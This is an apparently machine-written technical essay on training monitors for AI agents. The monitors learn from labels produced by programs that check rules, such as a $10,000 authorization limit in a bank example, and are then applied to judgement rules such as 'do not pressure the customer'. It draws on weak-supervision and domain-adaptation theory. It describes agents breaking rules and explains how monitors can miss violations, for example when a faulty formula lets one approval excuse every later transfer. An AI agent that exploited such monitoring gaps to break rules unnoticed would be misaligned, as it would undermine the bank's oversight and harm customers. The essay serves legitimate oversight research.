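# Training monitors on rules a program can check and using them on rules it cannot

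## Checkable rules, uncheckable rules and the idea of training across the gap

Companies increasingly let AI agents act on their behalf. An agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to software tools that let it look up an order, change a booking or move money. The company gives the agent rules, and since agents sometimes break them, it may add a monitor, a learned model that reads the trace (the record of what the agent received, said and did) and predicts whether the agent broke a rule.

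Training a monitor requires traces labeled as breaking or keeping a rule. For some rules, a program can label any number of traces, because checking the rule only means comparing an amount with a limit or finding an entry in a log. Other rules require a person's judgement, which is slow and expensive. One possible shortcut is to train the monitor on rules a program can check and then use it on rules that require judgement. It is an open question whether what the monitor learns from the first kind of rule carries over to the second.

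### An agent under three rules

Consider a customer-service agent at a bank that works under three rules:

- Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization.
- Always greet the customer warmly before anything else.
- Do not pressure the customer.

The authorization rule and the greeting rule follow examples in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a paper on auditing AI products. The authorization rule is checkable because a few lines of code can determine from the bank's transaction log whether the agent broke it. The pressure rule is uncheckable because no procedure over the log or the text defines what counts as pressure. The greeting rule is partly checkable. A program can verify that a greeting came first, but somebody has to judge whether it was warm.

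*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) makes the same distinction in financial regulation. Code can determine whether a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate. Rules that combine both kinds of requirement are common there too. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can check the deadline, but someone has to judge which conflicts are "material". Legal scholars have long made a similar distinction between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is determined only when someone judges the conduct. Whether code can check a rule has little to do with how hard it is to tell if the rule was broken. A checkable rule can be tedious to check, and a breach of an uncheckable one can be obvious to any reader, as when an agent threatens to close an account unless the customer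 signs today.

Rewriting the pressure rule so that a program can check it, for instance as a ban on phrases such as "last chance", changes what the rule prohibits. An agent can pressure a customer without using any of the banned phrases, and it can use one of them innocently. Rhodes mentions a precedent in psychiatry, where more specific diagnostic criteria increased agreement among clinicians without making the diagnoses more valid.

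The share of rules that a program can check depends on the setting. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements in three well-specified test suites for specialized agents, including customer-service agents, and found that conventional software checks, most of them simple, could enforce 74% of them. But of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 85% stated no verifiable requirement. They gave either no policy or broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

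Sorting rules into checkable and uncheckable also introduces errors. Rhodes asked four language models to classify individual conditions as checkable or not. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on regulatory text their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On the rules of one deployed credit agent, the models tended to make the same mistake, calling judgement rules checkable. GPT-4o did so for 71% of them, and a newer reasoning model for 92%. The sample held only 24 such rules, so the percentages are rough, but errors in this direction matter for training. A judgement rule misclassified as checkable gets a program that measures something else, and the monitor then learns from that program's labels.

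### What a formal oracle does

A formal oracle is a program that decides whether a trace breaks a formally written rule. The simplest kind is a rule script. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules, each with a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One example rule runs before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Solvers and proof checkers are also formal oracles. Solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can hold together, and proof checkers accept or reject each step of a mathematical proof.

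The authorization rule requires the authorization to come before the transaction. Some policy engines cannot express this order directly. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, a policy language that keeps no memory between requests. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, was designed for such rules. The authorization rule needs only two symbols, ¬ ("not") and W ("weak until"). The statement "p W q" holds if p is true at every step before the first step at which q is true. If q never becomes true, p must stay true throughout.

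Let *large* be true at any step where the agent processes a transaction above $10,000, and *approved* at any step where a human authorizes one. The rule then becomes:

¬*large* W *approved*

In words, no large transaction happens until an approval has happened. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape to stop a travel agent from booking a trip before it has checked the distance. It adds a solver for constraints on values, which would handle a limit like $10,000.

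A monitoring program evaluates the formula while the trace is still growing, so it needs three verdicts, which Alamdari and colleagues take from earlier work on software monitoring. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if no continuation could break it, and "open" otherwise. Here is a trace of four steps:

| Step | Event | *large* | *approved* | Verdict |
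|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to send $12,000 to a supplier | false | false | open |
| 2 | A supervisor authorizes the $12,000 transfer | false | true | satisfied |
| 3 | The agent sends the $12,000 | true | false | satisfied |
| 4 | The agent sends another $15,000, which nobody authorized | true | false | satisfied |

If the agent had sent the money before the supervisor's approval, the verdict would have changed to "violated" at that step. At step 4, the agent does what the bank wanted to forbid, but the formula still holds because one approval at step 2 lifted the restriction for the rest of the conversation.

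Writing a separate formula for each transaction fixes this: ¬*large*(x) W *approved*(x), where x is a particular transfer. For the $12,000 transfer, the verdict is "satisfied" from step 2 on. For the $15,000 transfer, it stays open for three steps and becomes "violated" at step 4. Anand and colleagues do the same for routes, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not count as one for Toronto–Montreal.

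### What the verdict guarantees

The oracle made no mistake in either case. Its verdict establishes only whether the written formula holds on the recorded facts, and people often write formulas that don't match what they mean. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into temporal logic. The students had taken lectures on the notation and the researchers had used it before, but 47% of the students' answers and 28% of the researchers' were wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that the formula constrained a single moment instead of the whole trace.

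The same problem occurs in mathematics, where the language is far more precise. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. Lean can correctly accept a proof of such a statement even though the proof does not settle the original problem. Testing helps find these errors but does not rule them out. Anand and colleagues use language models to translate manuals into formulas and compare the results on test traces, but they note that agreement on the traces does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

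The recorded facts are the other weak point. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitoring algorithm never gives a wrong "violated" or "satisfied", on the condition that something labels every event in the trace perfectly. A transfer amount in a bank's database comes close to meeting that condition. A field that the agent fills in itself does not. Rhodes describes a rule forbidding the credit agent to record a customer's consent without explicit consent: a program that reads the consent field merely confirms the agent's own account. (One can also let a learned model label the events and leave only the logic to a program, a design with its own failure patterns.)

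The training labels therefore match the formula exactly but may still be wrong about the rule. These errors are worse than random ones because they follow a pattern that a monitor can learn. For example, the training data for the first formula above would include many traces in which one approval excuses every later transfer, all labelled harmless, and a monitor trained on them would likely learn to accept that pattern.

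### The procedure, step by step

Applied to the bank, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The bank writes its checkable rules as formulas or scripts. The authorization rule alone would be a thin basis, so it adds others, such as a daily limit per account or an identity check before any change of address.
2. It collects traces, which must include violations. Capable agents make this harder: in tests by Hong and colleagues, the share of runs that broke a requirement in one benchmark fell from 52% to 20% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The bank may have to provoke violations or edit traces, for example by deleting the supervisor's approval.
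3. The oracle labels every trace under every rule. An open verdict needs a convention at the end of the trace. For a "not before" rule, a trace that ends without the forbidden event counts as harmless.
4. The bank takes a pretrained language model, the base model, and trains it until its verdicts match the oracle's labels.
5. It gives the trained monitor new conversations together with the sentence "Do not pressure the customer" and asks for a verdict.

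Only the last step has practical value. For the authorization rule, the bank can run the oracle, which is cheaper than a monitor and makes no reading errors. A policy engine cannot enforce the pressure rule. Mondl and colleagues note that theirs can block tool calls but cannot control behavior that consists only of dialogue, and an agent can pressure a customer without using a tool. Giving the engine the full text would not solve the problem, because "pressure" has no formal definition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same argument about "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meanings depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express.

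Step 5 might work because judging any rule takes some common skills. The monitor has to find the relevant passage in a long trace, keep track of who did what and when, notice exceptions, and compare the agent's conduct with the text of the rule. Training on oracle labels rewards all of these skills, but it also rewards reacting to anything else that predicts the label. If most violations in training involve five-digit sums, a monitor can do well by reacting to five-digit sums and learn nothing about pressure. Oracle labels contain no information about what pressure is, so the base model must already have that knowledge and the training must leave it intact. No known study applies the whole procedure to a truly uncheckable rule, so the evidence has to come from related work, such as the theory of weak supervision (learning from easily obtained, incomplete labels) and experiments that test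 part of the step from checkable to uncheckable rules.

### Three jumps of growing size

Claims that a monitor "generalizes" can refer to quite different distances between the cases it was trained on (the source) and the cases it has to judge (the target).

The smallest generalization is to new traces under the same rule. For example, a monitor trained on last month's transfers judges this month's, and the oracle can grade every verdict.

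A larger jump is to the same rule in ordinary language. A manager writes that anything over ten grand needs a sign-off, and the sign-off is a chat message reading "fine by me, go ahead" instead of a database entry. The rule means the same thing, but the oracle no longer has a field to read. People can still label such cases quickly and with little disagreement.

The largest jump is to a different rule, and its size varies a good deal. Moving from the authorization rule to a daily transfer limit keeps the evidence similar, and an oracle can check both rules. Moving from the authorization rule to the pressure rule changes the evidence from amounts and approvals to phrasing and persistence, and removes the oracle. Success at the first move is only weak evidence that the second will work. There is reason for caution even within judgement-like rules. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues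 (2026) trained a monitor on easily constructed misbehavior, and the gains stayed largely within similar kinds of misbehavior.

The greeting rule is only partly checkable. An oracle can label every trace in which the greeting came late or never came, but it cannot detect coldness in a greeting that came first. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks of this sort semi-verifiable, because a program can check part of the result.

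### Fixed-rule and rule-reading monitors

A fixed-rule monitor takes a trace and returns a verdict on the rule or list of rules it was trained on. A rule-reading monitor also takes the text of a rule, and only this design lets users check a new rule without retraining. A fixed-rule monitor for large transfers can be run on a conversation about a loan, but its verdict is still about large transfers. It would detect pressure in the conversation only if pressure and large transfers happened to occur together.

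In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a monitor with a fixed list of harm categories, on DynaBench, a set of conversations with user-written rules. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 1.87% of the violations. They then trained the same model on about 11,000 examples that paired traces with varying rules, and its accuracy on DynaBench rose from 51.57% to 71.82%.

According to *LPG* (2026), rule-reading monitors are attractive because they don't need retraining when the policy changes. But a monitor can accept a rule as input without using it. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that monitors trained on fixed categories often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to labels, and that putting a new rule into the prompt may not change their verdicts. Both *AdaGuard* and *SingGuard* address this by showing the monitor the same content under different rules, with a different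 correct answer each time. A formal oracle is well suited to producing such examples. If the limit is lowered from $10,000 to $5,000, rerunning the program gives every transfer between the two sums a new label with almost no effort. A monitor that ignores the text of the rule cannot fit both sets of labels.

### The base model as the baseline

Suppose the trained monitor catches 80% of the conversations in which the agent pressured a customer. To judge whether training helped, we need to know how many the base model catches when given the same traces and the same rule. Language models are pretrained on many descriptions of pushy salespeople, so a good one may catch 80% without any oracle labels. It may also catch 85%, in which case the monitor training made it worse by five points.

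Prompted models are a standard comparison in this field. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests three general models, with an authorization policy in their prompts, alongside dedicated monitors. Because the prompts and settings differ between systems, it compares whole configurations and does not attribute a difference to any one factor. To attribute a gain to oracle labels, a study would need to compare the same base model before and after training, with the same wording of the rule and the same examples in the prompt.

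The baseline also helps show where a gain could come from. Alamdari and colleagues asked language models whether one event in a trace eventually followed another. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy eventually fell to near chance. Training on oracle labels could plausibly improve this ability to keep track of events, which would help a monitor detect pressure that builds up over a long conversation. If the base model instead fails because it mistakes a polite but relentless sales pitch for good service, labels about transfers are unlikely to correct that.

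### Measuring a monitor

Two error rates describe a monitor's verdicts. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the monitor passes as fine, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Take 1,000 conversations at the bank, in 50 of which human reviewers found pressure:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No pressure | 95 | 855 | 950 |

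The miss rate is 10/50, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 95/950, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor guide when violations are rare. This monitor is right in 89.5% of cases, while a monitor that never flags anything would be right in 95%. The miss and false alarm rates also don't show the workload. The monitor flags 135 conversations, and only 40 of them contain pressure.

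Most monitors produce a suspicion score and flag a trace when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. If the base model has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%, comparing those rates with another model's does not show which model separates the cases better, since the two may use different thresholds. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random harmless case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for two violations and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for three harmless cases, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

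A monitor with a high AUROC on a new rule still needs a suitable threshold before it can be used. Suppose the bank chose a threshold of 0.5 on the authorization rule, and on the pressure rule the monitor scores every violation 0.3 and every harmless conversation 0.1. Its AUROC on the pressure rule is 1, but at that threshold it misses every violation. Finding a better threshold requires at least a few conversations that people have labeled for pressure.

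## Theory: learning from labels that cover only some cases

A monitor for the pressure rule would have to do well on cases that no oracle has labeled. Machine learning researchers have studied an easier version of this problem for about a decade. In their version, the question is the same for every example, such as whether a message is spam, but easily obtained labels cover only some of the examples. Their theory gives conditions under which good performance extends from labeled examples to unlabeled ones, and these conditions require more than accurate labels.

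### Rules that label some examples and skip the rest

In programmatic weak supervision, people write short programs that label training data in place of human annotators. Alexander Ratner and others introduced the idea in 2016 as "data programming". Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) describe the usual pipeline in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*. It starts with labeling functions, such as "if the review contains 'good', label it positive". When its condition does not hold, a labeling function abstains, returning no label. When several functions label the same example, a label model merges their labels, in the simplest case by majority vote. Developers then train an end model, often a pretrained neural network, on the merged labels, leaving out examples on which every function abstained. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*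 (2026) uses a slightly wider definition that also counts other models as labeling functions.

Hand-written rules can be precise and still leave most cases unlabeled. Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, used 73 rules to classify text messages as spam or not. The rules' labels were right 97.3% of the time but covered only 40% of the messages. A majority vote of the rules scored 48.4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. A model trained on 69 hand-labeled messages scored 89.0, and adding the rule-labeled messages to its training data raised the score to 92.5.

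### Why a word-counting model learns nothing new

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) describe two ways a model can improve on such labels, which they call pseudolabels. In pseudolabel correction, the trained model is more accurate than the labels it learned from. In coverage expansion, it performs well on examples the source never labeled. Correction could fix some of an oracle's wrong labels, but monitoring a rule that has no oracle requires coverage expansion.

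The running example is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The labeling rule marks a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", marks it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and abstains if the counts are equal. The rule covers 6% of the reviews in a standard collection from the film site IMDb.

A model that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. When Lang and colleagues trained one, it matched the rule's accuracy on the covered reviews and classified every uncovered review as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The same type of model reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so word counts contain enough information to predict sentiment much better than that. The first model did poorly because it could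 fit the two-word labels without using any other word.

They then trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. With the same two-word labels, it reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% with true labels. The classifier could not match the rule's labels exactly because the representation does not isolate the two words from the rest of the review. The features that separated the "incredible" reviews from the "horrible" ones also separated most of the other reviews into positive and negative.

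### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues state this contrast as a theorem. Let S be the covered examples and T the uncovered ones. The analysis treats each true class separately. Among the truly negative reviews, for example, S splits into those the rule labeled correctly and those it labeled wrongly.

Each example has a neighborhood, a set of other examples that count as close to it. The theorem works with any symmetric choice of neighborhoods, but neighbors in the same class must share a true label. For text, fluent paraphrases are a natural choice. One review in the paper describes watching the film as "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive. If "incredible" is removed, the sentence is still negative, but the rule no longer covers it. If "incredible" is replaced with "horrible", the rule covers the sentence and labels it correctly. Small edits like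 these connect the uncovered reviews to the covered ones.

A model is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbors the same verdict. The word-counting model is not robust on positive reviews, since its verdict flips when a paraphrase drops "incredible". The paper also proves a version of its result that relaxes this definition by allowing a small fraction of neighbors to get a different verdict, but this version requires a stronger condition on the data.

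Expansion measures how well the neighborhoods connect T to S. If the expansion c is 0.8 and a group of uncovered examples makes up 10% of T, the group's neighbors must make up more than 8% of the correctly labeled part of S. This condition has to hold for every group that is larger than a minimum share q of T and that some model of the chosen type could get wrong while being robust on it. The theorem also requires the same kind of connection between the examples that a model gets right and the wrongly labeled part of S.

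### The bound on uncovered cases

The proof rests on the fact that a robust model cannot make many mistakes on T without visible consequences on S. Suppose that the model is robust everywhere and wrong on a share u of T. By expansion, these mistakes have neighbors in at least a share cu of the correctly labeled part of S. Because the model is robust, it makes the same mistake on those neighbors, and there it disagrees with a correct label. The uncovered examples that it gets right, a share 1 − u, have neighbors in at least a share c(1 − u) of the wrongly labeled part, and there the model disagrees with a wrong label. If α is the share of wrong labels in S and ε the share of S on which the model disagrees with its labels, then

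ε ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u).

Solving for u gives a ceiling on the mistakes. The full result, Theorem 4.2 in the paper, adds the minimum group size q and the share ρ of T on which the model is not robust:

error on T ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ + max(q, (ε − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

The first term covers the non-robust examples. The theorem can't limit the model's errors on these examples, so the bound counts them all as errors and adds a small correction. The q stands for mistakes in groups too small for expansion to apply. In the fraction, subtracting cα accounts for the model's disagreement with wrong labels, and dividing by c magnifies the remaining disagreement when T has few connections to S. The theorem applies only if α is below one half and ε + ρ is smaller than c(1 − q − α).

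Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong (α = 0.10), the model disagrees with 12% of the labels (ε = 0.12), it is non-robust on 2% of T (ρ = 0.02), and q is 0.05. Only the expansion differs between the two columns:

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | 0.14 < 0.68 | 0.14 < 0.17 |
| Non-robust term | 1.125 × 0.02 = 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Fraction | 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.0625 | 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.625 |
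| Bound on the error | about 0.085 | about 0.65 |

With strong expansion, the model is wrong on at most about one in twelve uncovered cases. With weak expansion, the theorem allows an error rate worse than a coin flip, so the labels on S give no assurance about T, though the model may still be accurate there.

When c is small, the bound can stay weak even if the oracle makes no mistakes. The paper has a simpler bound, ρ + max(q, ε/(c(1 − α))), which needs expansion only toward correct labels and whose proof also works when no label is wrong. Suppose that the labels are perfect and the monitor disagrees with only 2% of them. With ρ and q as before, the bound is 0.07 for c = 0.8 but 0.52 for c = 0.04. If the monitor agreed with every label, a small c would not weaken the bound. But if the uncovered cases have no covered neighbors, c is zero and there is no bound, however accurate the oracle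 is.

### The film reviews, measured

To estimate expansion on the film reviews, Lang and colleagues generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model that could not output the two words. They then had GPT-4 write one of the words back in where they needed a covered neighbor. The errors in this table are the worst of five training runs of the SentenceBERT classifier:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
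|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on covered reviews | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Model's error on covered reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Expansion toward correct labels | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion toward wrong labels | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound for uncovered reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Model's error on uncovered reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Coverage expansion occurred in both classes, even though the labels covered only 6% of the reviews. Pseudolabel correction occurred only for negative reviews, where the model made about a third as many errors as the rule. A companion theorem on correction gave bounds of 0.05 and 0.37 for the covered reviews, and so correctly predicted which class would improve. In a later application to images of brain cells, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) reports a correction bound of 0.32 and a measured error of 0.17.

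The film-review bounds are somewhat too optimistic. Lang and colleagues left out the non-robust term when they computed them. This matters for negative reviews, because the entry condition fails with the measured values once the model is non-robust on more than about 2% of the uncovered reviews. They also estimated the expansion from the mistakes of only five trained classifiers, and another classifier might have made mistakes with fewer covered neighbors. Finally, they used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that had changed the sentiment, and nobody has such a classifier for a rule that no program can check.

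### When labels are wrong, and when to drop them

The correction result is relevant to the faulty authorization formula, under which one approval excuses every later transfer. Rewording the conversation leaves the approval in the log, so every paraphrase gets the same wrong label and the mislabeled traces have no correctly labeled neighbors. Deleting the first transfer together with its approval creates such neighbors, because the remaining $15,000 transfer is still a violation and the formula now labels it as one. A monitor that is robust to the removal of unrelated events could therefore end up more accurate than the formula, but robustness to rewording alone gives no reason to expect this.

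A program can also abstain where it is likely to be wrong. For example, a script that searches for pushy phrases such as "last chance" may mislabel most of the real cases of pressure if it labels every conversation without such a phrase as harmless, and the theorem no longer applies once α reaches one half. If the script abstains on those conversations instead, they are uncovered rather than mislabeled.

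Abstaining more often leaves fewer but cleaner labels. In their 2022 paper, Lang and colleagues work out this trade for two classes. Let a be the share of "violation" labels that are wrong and b the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. With the balance between the two labels held fixed, their bound on the extra error caused by imperfect labels grows in proportion to

1 / ((1 − a − b) · √coverage).

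A source that labels every example and is wrong 20% of the time in both directions has a value of 1.67, where lower is better. A source that labels half the examples and is wrong 5% of the time is slightly better, at 1.57. If the cleaner source labels only a quarter of the examples, its value rises to 2.22, which is worse than the noisier source's.

The derivation assumes that the labeling functions and the end model use separate views of each example, such as a radiologist's notes and the X-ray, and that these views are independent given the true label. This is also the best case for Theorem 4.2, with c = 1, q = 0 and no non-robust examples, and the numbers from the worked example would then give a bound of 0.025. A bank could approximate this by giving the oracle access to the database and the monitor only the conversation, although these views are unlikely to be fully independent given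 the true label.

The 2022 paper uses a measure called the cut statistic to drop suspect labels. It links each labeled example to its 20 nearest neighbors in a pretrained representation, then ranks examples by how much their labels agree with their neighbors' labels. Training only on the top-ranked examples improved average performance in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, label model and end model. The average gain across all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. *Trust Functions* (2026) replaces the fixed measure with a small network that uses the weaker model's internal state to predict whether its label is correct, but a rule script has no such internal state.

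The cut statistic could do harm when applied to oracle labels. Two traces that are identical except for the order of approval and transfer sit close together in most representations, and the oracle correctly gives them opposite labels. The cut statistic would treat this disagreement as a sign of error and tend to drop both traces, although such pairs are among the most instructive examples for a monitor. It would probably keep the traces that the faulty formula mislabels, because they resemble each other and share the same wrong label.

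### Newer results on learning from weaker labels

A model (the student) trained on labels from a weaker source (the teacher) can outperform that source, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected gain depends on how far the student departs from the teacher's labels. This fits Theorem 4.2, where a robust model has to disagree with the wrong labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds settings in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's error, and others in which there is no improvement.

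These results raise the question of whether to train a monitor until its verdicts match the oracle's labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze a small image network and find that, with plentiful data, it corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues. But stopping early is not always necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that in linear regression, a student trained to full convergence can outperform a teacher of the same capacity if the teacher labels enough new inputs. An oracle can supply that many labels, but in the paper's setting the teacher labels every training input, so the result concerns wrong labels, not missing ones.

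Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the accuracy of a labeling source is a poor guide to how well a student trained on it will do. The student learns the errors it can represent and filters out the rest, so two equally accurate sources can produce students of very different quality. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs and both sources' labels are the same and only the correct labels differ. A student trained on the first source does worse than that source in one world and much better in the other. Unlabeled data cannot reveal which world is the real one, but a modest number of correct labels can, and the number needed to choose among sources does not grow with the size of the student's representation. The proofs cover only students that depend linearly on their labels, so they do not apply to fine-tuning a whole language model. They are still a reason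 to doubt that a bank could choose among its oracles without any human judgements.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied missing labels. They trained small networks on problems whose labels they assembled from each network's own answers to easier parts. For addition, they split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks separately and joined the results. This gives the wrong answer when a digit carries from one block to the next, so they filtered those cases out of the training data. The trained network could still solve them, possibly because it had practiced carrying within blocks.

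In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The labels came from the two halves of the string, so no correct label described a run longer than any within a half. Accuracy fell sharply on strings with a longer run across the join, and was close to zero once that run was three symbols longer than any in the halves. Removing the wrong labels did not help, and the high average accuracy hid the failure. The networks were tiny and not pretrained on text, so the result does not transfer directly to monitors. It suggests that a gap in coverage is less serious when the missing cases need a familiar operation in a new place than when they need an answer unlike any in the training labels.

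### From uncovered cases to new rules

Applying Lang and colleagues' theorem to rules for AI agents is an untested extrapolation, because they did not write about monitors. The theorem is easiest to apply to a single rule, such as the authorization rule when some approvals are chat messages that the oracle cannot read. Each trace still has one right answer. Rewriting a database entry as a chat message turns a covered trace into an uncovered neighbor with the same answer. Such neighbors are easy to produce in large numbers, so strong expansion is plausible here.

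A new rule breaks the theorem's assumption that every case has one true label, because the same conversation can comply with the authorization rule and violate the pressure rule. The assumption holds again only if each case is a pair consisting of a rule and a trace, so the monitor must read the rule as well as the trace. S then contains the pairs whose rule an oracle can check, and T contains the pairs whose rule it cannot. Since the theorem treats each true class separately, it would give separate bounds on the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate for uncheckable rules.

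The theorem gives a useful bound only if pairs with an uncheckable rule have neighbors among the checkable pairs. Paraphrasing does not create such neighbors, because "do not pressure the customer" is uncheckable in any wording, but a related checkable rule might. Suppose the bank also forbids the agent to repeat an offer after the customer has clicked "decline" twice. A conversation in which the agent repeats the offer five more times breaks both rules, so pairing it with either rule gives the same true verdict, and the two pairs could count as neighbors. But it is hard to think of a similar checkable rule for a conversation in which the agent tells a customer that a good parent would buy the insurance. Expansion depends on the worst-connected group of possible mistakes, so a monitor that misses this sort of guilt-tripping could bring c down to almost zero. The theorem allows finer groups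 within a class, so the bank might get a useful bound for repeated offers but none for appeals to guilt.

Several steps of this argument are unproven. Nobody has shown that checkable and uncheckable rules are connected closely enough to give a useful c. Training on checkable pairs also does not guarantee that a monitor treats neighboring pairs alike, although the bank can test this without human labels by comparing the monitor's verdicts on both. The argument also requires neighbors to have the same true verdict, which similar text does not ensure. Transfers of $9,900 and $10,100 look almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the limit.

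Estimating c is harder still, because only people can judge which uncheckable cases the monitor gets wrong. With enough judged conversations to estimate c, the bank could measure the miss rate directly and would not need the bound. The theorem is more useful before training, when the bank chooses which checkable rules to write. A rule about repeated offers is a better candidate than another limit on transfers, even if the oracle for transfers makes fewer mistakes.

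## Theory: moving from one set of rules to another

The expansion theorem treats an uncheckable rule as a set of cases without labels. One can also treat it as a second learning problem, with its own traces and correct answers. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, studies how well a model trained on one problem does on another. Its best-known result includes a term for how much the two problems' correct answers conflict, and this term is decisive for a monitor that moves to a new rule.

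### The bound and its three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a function that gives each input its correct label. For a monitor, the inputs are traces and the function is the rule. Leaving out a sampling term that shrinks as the number of traces grows, their Theorem 2 is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

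The source error is the share of source traces that the monitor judges wrongly, which an oracle can measure.

The divergence d compares the traces in the two domains without using their labels. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of monitors in the class of models under consideration, between how often the pair disagrees on source traces and how often it disagrees on target traces. If the source contains only transfers and the target only insurance sales, two monitors may agree on every transfer but disagree on many sales, which would make d large.

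The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can reach.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the model whose source and target errors add up to λ. Wherever the trained monitor is wrong on the target, either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the monitor's target error is at most h\*'s target error plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

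Suppose a monitor is wrong on 4% of source traces, ½d is 0.10, and the best single model is wrong on 2% of source traces and 3% of target traces, so λ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.19. If λ were 0.30, the bound would be 0.44.

A bank could roughly estimate the divergence d without any labels by training a classifier to tell source traces from target traces. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target, and found that training on more distant product categories led to higher error on clothing. But their estimate can be too low and never too high, so a small value does not prove that the domains are close.

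Estimating λ, like estimating expansion, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore λ for product reviews because a word of praise is usually praise whatever the product, but we cannot make the same assumption about two different rules.

### Two rules that disagree on 30% of the traces

Take 1,000 conversations at the bank and judge each one under both the authorization rule and the pressure rule:

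| | Pressure | No pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization rule broken | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Authorization rule kept | 125 | 675 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The two rules require different verdicts in 175 + 125 = 300 conversations. A monitor that ignores the rule's text gives a conversation the same verdict under both rules, so in each of these 300 it is wrong under one of them. Its source error and target error therefore add to at least 0.30.

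If the monitor is perfect on the authorization rule, it misses 125 of the 150 cases of pressure, a miss rate of 83%, and flags 175 of the 850 harmless conversations. If it instead flags only the 25 conversations that break both rules, its errors are 0.175 on the source and 0.125 on the target, which again add up to 0.30. Adding a million labeled transfers or using a larger model would not change the sum.

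The traces are the same in both domains, so d is zero. If the class of models contains a perfect monitor for either rule, λ is exactly 0.30. For a monitor with no source error, the bound then equals the actual target error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows more generally that adaptation can fail even when divergence is zero. Some later bounds avoid λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace it with the error that one domain's labeling function makes in the other domain, using whichever direction gives the smaller error. In the bank's case, this error is also 0.30.

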